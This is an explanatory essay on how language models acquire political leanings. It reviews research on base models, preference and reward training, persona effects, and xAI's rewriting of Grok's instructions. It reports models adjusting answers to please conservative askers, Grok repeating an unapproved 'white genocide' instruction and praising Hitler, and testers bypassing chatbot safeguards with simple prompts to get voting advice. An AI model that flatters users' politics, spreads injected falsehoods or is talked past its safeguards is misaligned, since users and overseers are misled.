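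Language can affect whether a chatbot answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. The gap is weak evidence about the model's weights, because a filter outside the model could have caused it.

### Base models that already lean

Ceron and colleagues, whose counts of political text appeared earlier, found that OLMo 3 had political leanings before post-training. Its base model leaned the same way as its tuned versions, though more weakly, and its position was not statistically clear on two of the eight issues. The correlation between a model's stances and those in its training text was 0.91 or 0.92 for the base model, 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 after preference training. With only eight issues, these figures are too close to rank.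 The researchers conclude that the match between text and model is already there after pretraining.

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, had reported a result closer to Bladon and Bent's. He gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots and five base models. The chatbots mostly leaned left, but the base models scored near the center, close to what random answers would produce.

Rozado rightly calls his base model results inconclusive. On average, 42% of the base models' replies were unusable, compared with 11% of the chatbots'. He used GPT-3.5 to match replies to the tests' options, and when he checked samples by hand, he agreed with its choices only 56% of the time for the base models, compared with 93% for the chatbots. As with the small models in the German election test, erratic answers could be hiding a real political lean.

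These results conflict less than they seem to, because national loyalty and left-right leaning are separate and could enter a model at different stages of training. Writers in different countries praise different governments, so a model trained on a mixture of their text might not favor any government overall until post-training. The left-right imbalance is much the same in every public text collection that Ceron and colleagues examined, so a base model could learn it directly.

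Base models are also poor at answering questions. Six of the seven in Bladon and Bent's test put at least 99% of their probability on "A" and "B", but a model can predict from the prompt that a letter comes next without treating the question as a request for a judgment.

Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, found a fairer way to compare the two kinds of model. They showed each model 60 survey questions with the answers of one member of the Swiss parliament, and then had it predict that person's answer to another question. They repeated this for the other members and calculated

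bias = average predicted probability of "yes" − actual share of "yes"

This suits base models, because pretraining prepares them to continue a half-completed questionnaire. In Llama 3.1 70B, post-training hardly changed the bias on statements about free markets and redistribution. But on the statement that it is best for a child if one parent stays home full-time, the bias went from +21 points to −26.5. About 30% of the politicians had agreed, while the base model predicted roughly 51% and the post-trained model about 3%.

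The smaller Llama model changed in the same way on that statement. This is evidence that post-training can add a socially progressive slant, at least on one question about family life, without changing economic positions. The method didn't work on every model. An early OLMo base model predicted "no" for every question.

Pretraining seems to give many base models a weak left lean, which post-training makes more consistent and sometimes strengthens. The evidence for pretraining's role comes mainly from OLMo 3, the only model Ceron and colleagues studied for which they had training text and test results from every stage.

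### What the example answers teach

Bladon and Bent could not tell which part of post-training caused the shifts. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Value Drifts* by training Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and testing them during training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

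The study compared two popular sets of example answers, neither designed to teach a model about immigration. WildChat consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 72% of its examples about immigration were neutral. Alpaca consists of machine-written tasks and answers, and 67% of its examples about immigration were supportive. Training the small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca hardly changed its share of neutral answers but raised its share of supportive ones by 15 points.

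A developer who trains a model on WildChat also copies ChatGPT's caution. Rozado suggested that such copying might help explain why chatbots from different companies lean the same way politically, but doubted it could account for all of them.

Preference training usually changed less. In theory, training against a reward model produces

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

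where β sets how far the scores can move the model. Suppose a model gives a left-leaning answer 80% of the time and a right-leaning one 20%, odds of 4 to 1. If both answers score the same, the odds stay at 4 to 1. If the right-leaning answer scores one point higher and β is 1, the odds fall to 4/2.72, or about 1.5 to 1, and the model still leans left 60% of the time.

In the standard preference data that Bhatia and colleagues examined, the better and worse answers mostly took similar positions and differed in style, so the scores did little to shift the model's politics. The researchers call the resulting changes minimal, which seems to understate some of their own figures, since one method raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 percentage points and another by 20.

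They then built pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 53 points. Training with a reward model still left the answers almost unchanged, because that procedure penalizes a model for moving far from its earlier answers. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

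Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar division in Gemini. Most of the safety-related behavior they studied came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together rather than from later reinforcement learning. They did not study politics, and they caution against applying the result to other models.

### Raters, reward models and company rules

The best-known early evidence about raters comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models, now long outdated, and scored how closely the distribution of each model's answers matched those of 60 groups of people, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

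OpenAI's base model davinci was closest to moderates (0.792) and about equally close to liberals (0.774) and conservatives (0.773). The tuned text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals (0.721) than to conservatives (0.683). It matched every political group less closely than davinci did, partly because it often put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while people within each group disagree. The tuned models also moved toward the views of educated, high-income people.

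These groups resembled the raters OpenAI had described for an earlier model, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpenAI had not disclosed who rated its commercial models. A tuned model from AI21 Labs stayed close to the base models' pattern, so human feedback doesn't always have this effect.

A controlled experiment shows that raters' politics can change a model. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback based on real survey answers. The simulated raters were 90% Democrats for one copy and 90% Republicans for the other, while the questions and candidate answers were identical.

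On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies of a small Qwen model chose different answers 41% of the time, compared with 21% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral 7B. Some of these differences may be random, and the researchers did not train two copies on the same feedback to measure how much. But in all five runs for each model, the copy trained on Democratic raters' feedback gave answers that were on average more popular among Democrats.

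The effect also spread between topics. When Törnberg and colleagues left out all feedback on one area, such as economic policy, the Qwen copies still differed there in the expected direction, though the other models did so less reliably. The 90/10 split was deliberately extreme. In a smaller experiment that drew both copies' feedback from the whole population, the difference almost disappeared. But the copies started with identical weights, so a difference in capability can't explain why their politics diverged.

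Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so its scores reflect more than its raters' views. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and a Llama-based one to "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

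The difference came from the base models. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly disappear. Qwen still differed from the other two at that point. Preferring "freedom" to "love" is not a political position, but the result shows how a reward model can reintroduce values from pretraining during post-training.

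The gap between the tuned Gemma and Llama models also tended to grow with size, across models from 1 to 70 billion weights. If greater capability led models to the same values, the gap should have shrunk, so its growth fits the mixed view.

Developers' written rules, such as OpenAI's "Model Spec" and Anthropic's "constitution", are another influence. Raters apply such rules together with their own judgment. Someone has to decide which questions have a right answer, whose views deserve consideration and when the model should decline to take sides.

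Timoneda found large differences between companies' models in 7,500 conversations in which simulated users first revealed their politics. On abortion, GPT took a position and adapted it to each user, while Google's Gemma declined to take one with any user. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. All the systems readily sided with users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the ones that held back on abortion were able to take sides. Outsiders usually can't tell whether such behavior comes from training or from instructions and filters added later.

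### The character a model learns to play

Post-training might also change a model's politics without any political examples or raters. According to Anthropic's "persona selection model", pretraining teaches a model to imitate many real and fictional characters, including the assistant, and post-training then adjusts how the assistant behaves.

If so, a base model could look neutral because its answers come from many characters who disagree. Training it to answer politely and carefully would select a narrower group of them. If people who write that way in the pretraining text tend to hold liberal views, the assistant could pick up those views too. This would explain how a neutral-looking base model could become a left-leaning assistant, even if every training example were about cooking or computer code.

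Some evidence supports the first part of this account. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to acting as an assistant. They found a very similar pattern in base models, where it was associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. They did not show that these characters come with political opinions.

Predictions of such side effects can be wrong. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative, in line with stereotypes of coastal and Southern fans. Although the training had no political content, both copies' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but they usually moved together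 and in no clear direction.

A more direct test would need no post-training. Researchers could have a base model continue dialogues in which a therapist or a police officer answers political questions, then check whether the therapist's answers are closer than the officer's to those of the finished assistant.

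## Rewarding truth: reward models that lean left

Assistants learn politeness, caution and honesty together, so it is hard to tell which of these, if any, causes a political lean. To isolate honesty, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) at MIT's Center for Constructive Communication trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones (*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*). Nearly all of these models gave higher scores to left-wing statements than to right-wing ones. Hagendorff later cited this result as evidence that honesty itself moves models to the left.

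### Training on facts, testing on politics

Fulay and colleagues started with three Pythia models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights. They showed each model pairs of statements, one true and one false, and adjusted its weights until the true one tended to score higher. MIT News' *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias* gives as examples the true statement that the British Museum is in London and the false statement that the Danube is the longest river in Africa.

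The pairs came from four collections. TruthfulQA has questions that can lead people and models to repeat popular misconceptions. FEVER has claims about people, places and other subjects from Wikipedia, and SciQ has science questions. The researchers made the fourth by having GPT-4 and Gemini write 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods. They read several hundred of these and judged 90 to 95% to be clearly true or clearly false.

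The researchers also searched the collections for political content, using a list of keywords from GPT-4 and reading the examples that matched. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other collections touched on politics. SciQ had 35 examples about climate change, including a question about the main cause of recent global warming, whose correct answer was "human actions". The researchers removed all such examples before training. They then used GPT-3.5 to check 1,000 examples from each collection, which also turned up very little political content.

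For the political test, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on the same topic. None of these statements appeared in the training data, so any difference in their scores had to come from something other than training on them. The researchers trained models of three sizes on each of four collections, and repeated each of the twelve combinations five times with different samples. The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in eleven of the twelve combinations.

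### How large the lean was, and on which topics

Fulay and colleagues also tested three ordinary reward models, which other groups had trained on human preferences, and all three leaned left. The gap for each topic below is the sum of that topic's coefficient and the general coefficient in the paper's regression. A positive number means that left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained models |
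|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | +0.67 | +0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | +0.54 | +0.12 |
| Renewable energy | +0.86 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.35 | +0.10 |
| Climate change | +1.37 | +0.07 |
| Healthcare | +0.54 | −0.02 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.48 | −0.15 |

The usual formula for reward models converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater will prefer one statement to the other. A gap of 1.37 corresponds to about an 80% chance that a rater will prefer the left-leaning statement. For the truth-trained models, the gap on labor unions corresponds to 56%, and the average gap over the regression's 15 topics (0.04) to only 51%. The same average for the ordinary models (0.67) corresponds to 66%. These comparisons are rough because reward scores have no fixed scale and the averages include the smallest models, but truth training seems to have produced a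 much weaker lean than training on human preferences did.

The topics on which the models leaned left are more surprising than the size of the lean. The ordinary models leaned furthest left on climate change, the standard example of a subject where the evidence favors the left. The truth-trained models leaned further left on unions, gay rights, renewable energy and immigration than on climate change, and they preferred the right's position on the death penalty.

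The lean usually grew with the size of the model. This comparison is cleaner than most because all Pythia models learned from the same text, but the researchers adjusted every weight in the smallest model and trained only a small set of added weights for the two larger ones, which takes less compute. Even the largest is a weak model by current standards. The pretraining text also leans left, so a larger model may have absorbed more of that lean.

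A later study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), reached a different result. It tested seven reward models, including two of the ordinary ones from the MIT study, on 493 opinion-poll questions. The models' scores best matched the answers of people from the American South with less formal education, and poorly matched those of groups with more extreme political views. The two findings can both be right, because Elle converted the scores for all possible answers into percentages and compared them with how a group's answers were spread. A model that scores every answer about equally will match a group whose members disagree, even if it scores the left's answer slightly higher each time.

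### Where the lean could have come from

Many of the political statements make no factual claim, which weakens the simplest explanation for the left lean: that more left-wing statements are true, so a model that has learned to reward truth rewards the left as a by-product. "Paid family leave should be mandated by law," for example, is a demand, and nothing in science questions would show it to be true or false. It is also hard to think of a fact about rivers or museums that would count in favor of both labor unions and the death penalty.

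Style could also explain the lean. If false statements in the training data contained more negative words, for example, and so did right-wing statements, the model could have learned to give those words lower scores. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple program that only counts words and phrases of up to three words. On the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, it showed the same political lean as the reward models, so style is a likely explanation there. On the other three collections, its results had no clear relation to the reward models' results.

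Such a program would miss subtler cues, and the political statements may contain some. In several of the printed examples, the right-leaning statement condemns something (gay rights "undermine" tradition, subsidies "distort" the market), while the left-leaning one promises jobs or equal treatment. According to the paper, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to keep each pair similar in style and length, but the prompt in the paper's appendix doesn't include that instruction.

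True text can carry political cues. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote several sets of answers to the same 200 economics questions, all factually defensible and in dry academic prose. Training GPT-4.1 on a set that emphasized free markets moved it to the right on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice, and training it on a left-leaning set moved it to the left. Even a set intended to be balanced moved it slightly right. Defensible claims can therefore push a model in either direction, depending on how a developer selects and words them. However, economics is a political subject, and the MIT team had removed nearly all political material.

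The lean may also have been in Pythia from the start. Yoon Kim, an MIT professor who did not work on the study, told MIT News that language models learn "entangled representations", in which one kind of knowledge is hard to separate from another. The Pile, Pythia's pretraining text, leans left on all eight issues that Ceron and colleagues measured. If its writers mostly treat both the location of the British Museum and the value of unions as settled, a model could store the two in a similar way, and training that rewards one would also raise the score of the other. Christian and colleagues showed that reward models keep some values from their base models, though not specifically political ones. They note that the MIT study did not determine the source of the lean it found.

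The closest thing to a repeat of the MIT experiment supports this last explanation. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained classifiers to tell truth from falsehood using the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. Their 9,192 statements came from uncontroversial Wikipedia articles. Each false statement was a small edit of a true one, such as calling *2001: A Space Odyssey* a romantic comedy, so the true and false statements could differ little in style. The classifiers then rated most contested liberal claims as true, including claims about election integrity and the COVID-19 pandemic.

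When Kozlowski and colleagues told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, the same classifiers rated most of those liberal claims as false but still sorted ordinary facts correctly at least 88% of the time. If the liberal ratings had come from knowledge of the facts, changing the character should not have reversed them without also disrupting the ratings of ordinary facts. The classifiers seem to detect what the current character would accept as true, and the default assistant accepts more liberal claims. Even as a conservative, though, the model rarely denied climate change. Llama had also been through post-training, unlike the Pythia models that the MIT team started from.

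### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The MIT study has no comparison group, and *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) suggests that it needs one. In that paper, fine-tuning often changed the political scores of Gemma and Llama models significantly, whatever the content of the training text. Researchers could train a second set of Pythia reward models on the same pairs with the labels "true" and "false" assigned at random. If those models also leaned left, the lean would not come from learning the truth.

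If they did not, three further tests would help to tell the explanations apart:

| Test | Left-wing statements are more often true | Style cues | Lean already in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on true and false statements that differ by a word or two | Lean remains | Lean disappears | Lean remains |
| Score only political statements that make no factual claim | Lean disappears | Lean remains | Lean remains |
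| Train on the same facts, starting from a base model whose text leans right | Lean remains | Lean remains | Lean moves right |

The last test matters most. Talkie, the model of 1930, and its modern twin would be a convenient pair for it, provided the researchers used only facts known by 1930. The starting models should also know those facts about equally well, because otherwise a difference between them could reflect knowledge rather than politics.

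### Hagendorff's argument that aligned models must lean left

Hagendorff thinks that a left-wing lean is what developers should expect. Their usual aim is alignment, which in his paper means making a model helpful, harmless and honest. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's political lean comes from post-training and not simply from internet text.
2. In practice, training for harmlessness means preventing hate speech, harassment, exclusion and unfair treatment, which are central concerns of progressives.
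3. Training for honesty means following the best evidence and expert consensus, which the right, and especially the far right, rejects more often.
4. Developers' rules leave out the values that conservatives add, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity.
5. Therefore, a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left.

He concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment. Unlike the moral argument from intelligence, his argument doesn't require a model to discover moral truths, since the developer supplies the values.

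The claim about post-training is at best half right. Rozado used another model to classify base models' policy recommendations and found that they also tend to lean left, though more mildly than chatbots' do. OLMo 3 leaned the same way before post-training as after it. Hagendorff's argument can still hold, because training for harmlessness could strengthen a lean that began in the pretraining text.

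The link between harmlessness and the left is more doubtful, because conservatives appeal to harm and fairness too. One of GPT-3.5's right-leaning statements in the MIT study is that abortion should be banned because it takes a human life, which is a claim about harm. People who want longer prison sentences often point to future victims. Opponents of racial preferences in university admissions call them unfair, while supporters say it would be unfair to abolish them. A rule to avoid harm doesn't settle any of these disputes until someone decides whose harm counts and how much.

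Hagendorff also cites research finding that left-led governments tend to spend less on the military and do more to reduce inequality, and that American states with liberal policies have longer life expectancy. These are correlations, and some of the outcomes count as reductions in harm only from a certain point of view. People who believe a strong army prevents wars, for example, would see lower military spending as a danger.

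His premises also don't support the word "must", because they are mostly about tendencies. He says that certain norms "correlate" with liberal principles and that respect for science is "more often" found in the center or on the left. Developers also chose to leave loyalty and authority out of their rules, and they could change that. The conclusion should therefore be that models lean left when developers train them under today's rules, which is a version of the training explanation.

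Helpfulness, the third aim of alignment, can shift a model's answers in another direction, though it has almost no part in the argument. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six leaned left by default but moved right when the person asking was a conservative Republican. The models that leaned furthest left by default moved the most. Google's Gemini gave both sides in nearly all its answers to the Washington Post, which suggests that a developer can train for harmlessness without getting one-sided answers. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests the same, as it describes a tuned model that gives balanced answers when no test forces it to choose.

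### Care and fairness, loyalty, authority and purity

Hagendorff's point about missing values comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop. According to this theory, people's moral judgments rest on several basic concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (or sanctity). Liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives accept these too but give the other three more weight than liberals do.

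Neuman and colleagues asked seven chatbots to rank the five foundations by importance in their own "ethical logic". All seven put care first and fairness second, and differed only in how they ordered the rest. GPT-4o, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity put purity third, while Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek put loyalty third. When the researchers sent these results to Haidt, he replied, "Amazing, they all lean left", which gave the paper its title. The title slightly overstates the later results, because Gemini had no measurable lean on a dozen standard measures of ideology.

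The paper proposes four overlapping causes:

- The training text comes disproportionately from urban, college-educated and Western writers, who tend to emphasize individual rights and the avoidance of harm.
- Human raters, working under guidelines from mostly Western organizations, reward answers that are inclusive and avoid judgmental language.
- The theories that dominate academic ethics, such as utilitarianism, apply the same principles to everyone, which brings them close to care and fairness.
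- Safety training steers models away from arguments about authority or purity, because these are more likely to cause a public backlash.

Counts of public training text support the first cause, and experiments with simulated raters show that the second is possible. The influence of academic ethics is harder to assess because the paper doesn't test it separately. It is also partly a special case of the first cause, since models learn academic ethics from text.

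Much of the paper's evidence, including the ranking of the foundations, consists of what chatbots say about themselves. A chatbot that calls care its highest value may not act on it. The researchers also asked the models how they would have answered the ideology questions without fine-tuning. The models estimated that their average distance from a typical American, in the liberal direction, would shrink from 13% to 3%. Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that a model has no record of which stage of training produced an answer. It can only guess, probably from articles about how chatbots come to lean left.

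They checked these estimates against one real pair, the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version was 11% more liberal on average, which seemed to confirm the estimates, but most of that difference came from one set of questions about sexism, on which the two versions were 95% of the scale apart. The average difference over the other eleven measures is about 3%. The base model strongly agreed with every sexist statement and with nearly every statement on an authoritarianism scale, yet it also had the most liberal score possible on a Pew questionnaire, so it may have been agreeing with whatever it was given.

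Other methods give less uniform results on the moral foundations. Christian and colleagues compared how reward models score words that psychologists associate with each foundation. When they asked for the best thing in the world, models built on Llama ranked words about authority and fairness higher than models built on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Each family thus ranked a mix of "liberal" and "conservative" foundations higher than the other did. The results for loyalty, authority and sanctity are less certain, because they didn't reverse as expected when the researchers asked for the worst thing.

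Changing the role a model plays can also reverse its moral judgments. Kozlowski and colleagues trained three classifiers on uncontroversial examples of right and wrong, such as being honest with an employer or lying about being sick, then applied them to disputed conduct involving abortion, guns and labor unions. The classifiers gave typical conservative choices a 3% to 21% probability of being acceptable when the model played a liberal, and 67% to 97% when it played a conservative. The model's concept of ordinary decency was nearly the same in both roles, so it is compatible with either side's politics.

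Neuman and colleagues offer a more flattering interpretation of the lean, comparing language models to people behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own race, class or talents. A model has no race or class to protect, so it may judge more impartially than people can. But talkie has no race or class to protect either, and it described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful" because of differences of race. A model with no interests of its own can still pick up the views of the people who wrote its training text.

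### Whether the facts favor one side

Hagendorff is right that honesty can have political consequences. Humans are causing climate change and vaccines save lives, and where one party's politicians deny this, an honest model will contradict them more often. He cites research finding that such denial is more common on the far right. But these issues are only a small part of politics, and the evidence on economic questions is more mixed.

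Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, started from 10,490 findings in leading economics and finance journals about whether one thing raises or lowers another. They had four language models state what supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect. The two sides' expectations differed in 1,056 cases. The published finding matched one side in 878 of these, the interventionists in 507 (58%) and the free-market side in 371 (42%). Two economics professors reviewed a sample of the classifications and accepted more than 93% of them.

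A model that accurately reported all of these findings would therefore contradict the economic left about two times in five. But this split depends on which questions economists study and which results journals publish, so a different selection could produce a different majority.

Lee and colleagues then asked 20 models to predict the findings. Seventeen were more accurate when the interventionists were right. Proprietary models averaged 72.5% on those findings and 64.1% on the ones that supported free markets, and open models averaged 66.1% and 51.9%. The researchers describe this as an ideological bias, but much of it could come from sensible guessing. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest in the same 58-to-42 proportion as the published findings. It would be right on

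0.40 + 0.60 × 0.58 = 75% of the interventionist findings

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.42 = 65% of the free-market findings

This is close to what the proprietary models achieved. This kind of guessing doesn't explain why the gap was 20 points in healthcare but only 1 point in trade, so some subjects probably carry a political assumption. Two Qwen base models also had the gap, and it grew after post-training.

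The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored about 83% on both the free-market and the interventionist findings. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the free-market findings, while GPT-5.2 did 10 points better on the interventionist ones. Better knowledge of economics can apparently remove the lean, but doesn't always. On these questions, the less accurate models often leaned toward intervention, which counts against the idea that a more truthful model must move further left.

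Even complete knowledge would leave most political questions open. Andrew Hall points out that people can agree on the facts about the death penalty and still differ over values, and the same is true of many other political questions. The abstract of Hall's study of perceived slant, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), describes the study's 30 topics as mostly value-laden.

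Suppose, for example, everyone agrees that a minimum wage increase would give 98 workers an extra $2,000 a year and eliminate the jobs of two others, who earn $25,000 each. The gains come to $196,000 and the losses to $50,000, so a person who counts every dollar equally will support the increase. Another person may think losing a job is five times as bad as losing the pay alone, because people also lose skills and self-respect. That person will count the loss as $250,000 and oppose the increase. Training a model to prefer true statements could teach it the wage and employment figures, but the weight it gives to a lost job would have to come from somewhere else.

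## Setting a model's politics on purpose: Grok, Arya and Gemini

Facts about wages and jobs don't determine how much a lost job should matter, but a developer can try to decide that for the model. The quickest way is to rewrite the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every request. Fine-tuning a finished model on chosen answers takes more work and changes the model's weights. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, has rewritten the system prompt of its chatbot Grok quickly and in public, so Grok is the best-documented case.

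### Grok's instructions in 2025

xAI launched Grok in 2023 and has described its aims as political neutrality and being "maximally truth-seeking". Musk often found its answers too "woke". In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* describes how the Times reconstructed what xAI did next. Reporters accessed Grok through its developer interface, gave it the instructions xAI had used on different dates, and asked each version the same 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago.

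| Date in 2025 | Change to the instructions | Effect on Grok's answers |
|---|---|---|
| May | An employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa without approval | Grok repeated the claim in public until xAI disabled the warning |
| By July 6 | xAI told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers | Grok associated the left with more violent incidents since 2016; the version of May 16 had declined to answer |
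| July 11 | xAI told it not to "blindly trust" sources such as the mainstream media | Grok insisted that there are two genders; on July 8 it had called the number "potentially infinite" |
| July 15 | xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers | |

The answers about violence don't strictly contradict each other, because one side could commit more attacks while the other kills more people. But a reader would probably take the second answer as a reversal of the first.

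Other answers moved closer to Musk's views. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his regular concerns, according to WBUR (2025). Fortune (2025) reported on July 8 that Grok had told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

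By July 11, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the 41 questions, mostly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Together, these shifts are roughly in a libertarian direction. Perhaps an instruction to distrust established sources leads a model to adopt a libertarian character rather than a conservative one, though nobody has tested this.

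The instructions also had an effect xAI clearly did not want. In early July, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler's leadership and called itself "MechaHitler", according to The Decoder. The company apologized and temporarily suspended the "politically incorrect" instruction. People who describe themselves as politically incorrect online range from critics of campus speech codes to neo-Nazis, so a model that imitates them may adopt views its developer did not intend.

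xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. On the same questions, its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The shift to the right in the public version therefore came mainly from a few sentences of text, and the weights underneath gave answers much like everyone else's.

Grok 4, which xAI released that July, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. xAI said this was wrong for a truth-seeking AI and told the model to rely on its "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views before it answers* (2025). Another instruction, printed in *Don't Change My View* (2025), let Grok 4 ignore a user's demand that it answer a subjective political question in a particular format or in a partisan way.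 If Grok 4 is given a forced-choice test with that instruction in place, the results reflect the instruction as well as the model.

### Later versions of Grok

Two tests of Grok from the second half of 2025 ranked it differently against its rivals, but neither suggests that xAI had yet built a conservative model. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by Promptfoo, a company that sells tools for testing models, places Grok 4 to the right of most rivals but still left of center. It also found Grok harsher on Musk's companies than any other model it tested. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that American readers recruited by Hall, Westwood and Grimmer rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025.

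By 2026, the change was easier to see. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 in conversations where simulated users first revealed their politics. On abortion, Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Grok 4.3 also adapted its answers on gun control, which the users had not mentioned before, and went further than the other five systems in accommodating climate skeptics. Grok's average position hardly changed between the versions, so an audit that reported only an average would not have shown these differences.

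In the Washington Post's June 2026 test, Grok 4.3 gave nearly equal numbers of left-only and right-only answers. On trans rights, it gave only the right's position. That matches Musk's public stance, and The Decoder takes it as a sign that someone had intervened on particular topics. This is plausible, but one topic out of about thirty could also have turned out this way without any intervention.

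### An encyclopedia written by Grok

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, shows what the model writes when it isn't asked for its opinion, as it is in questionnaires. It opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared the site's biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians with Wikipedia's.

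They used a classifier, a model that sorts text, to estimate for each sentence the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between the two across its sentences. Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law banning abortion after a fetal heartbeat is detected. Grokipedia introduces the same fact with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", which raised the estimated probability that the author supports conservatives from almost 0 to almost 1.

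About nine in ten Republican biographies were further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with about half of Democratic ones. For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos could relate the difference to voting records, using a standard score that is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

Grokipedia shifts a Republican with a score of +0.5 about 0.18 to the right and a Democrat with a score of −0.5 about 0.05 to the left. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3. Grokipedia therefore exaggerates the differences between politicians and, to a smaller degree, shifts them to the right overall.

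Musk's political spending seems to make no difference to how far Republicans' biographies shifted right. His political action committee had spent at least $100,000 on the races of 27 Republicans. Their biographies shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. That gap could easily be due to chance.

Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, much as chatbots adapt to their users. But their classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing one, so longer descriptions of a conservative's positions would also look conservative. They also didn't have other models write the same biographies, so the exaggeration may be common to language models rather than something xAI chose.

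### Voting advice before the 2026 midterms

Convovo tested models on nearly 500 races in October 2026 and found the widest political gap so far between two leading models. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. The researchers reached both models through the developer interface.

IBTimes UK reports that the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to recommend anyone when asked the same question. OpenAI objected that the test therefore didn't reflect what its users experience. Parikh, who led the research, replied that simple prompts could get past the apps' safeguards, and that the recommendations then largely matched his earlier results.

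The models used different sources. Grok cited the social network X in 41% of its answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It also used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has content agreements with the last three.

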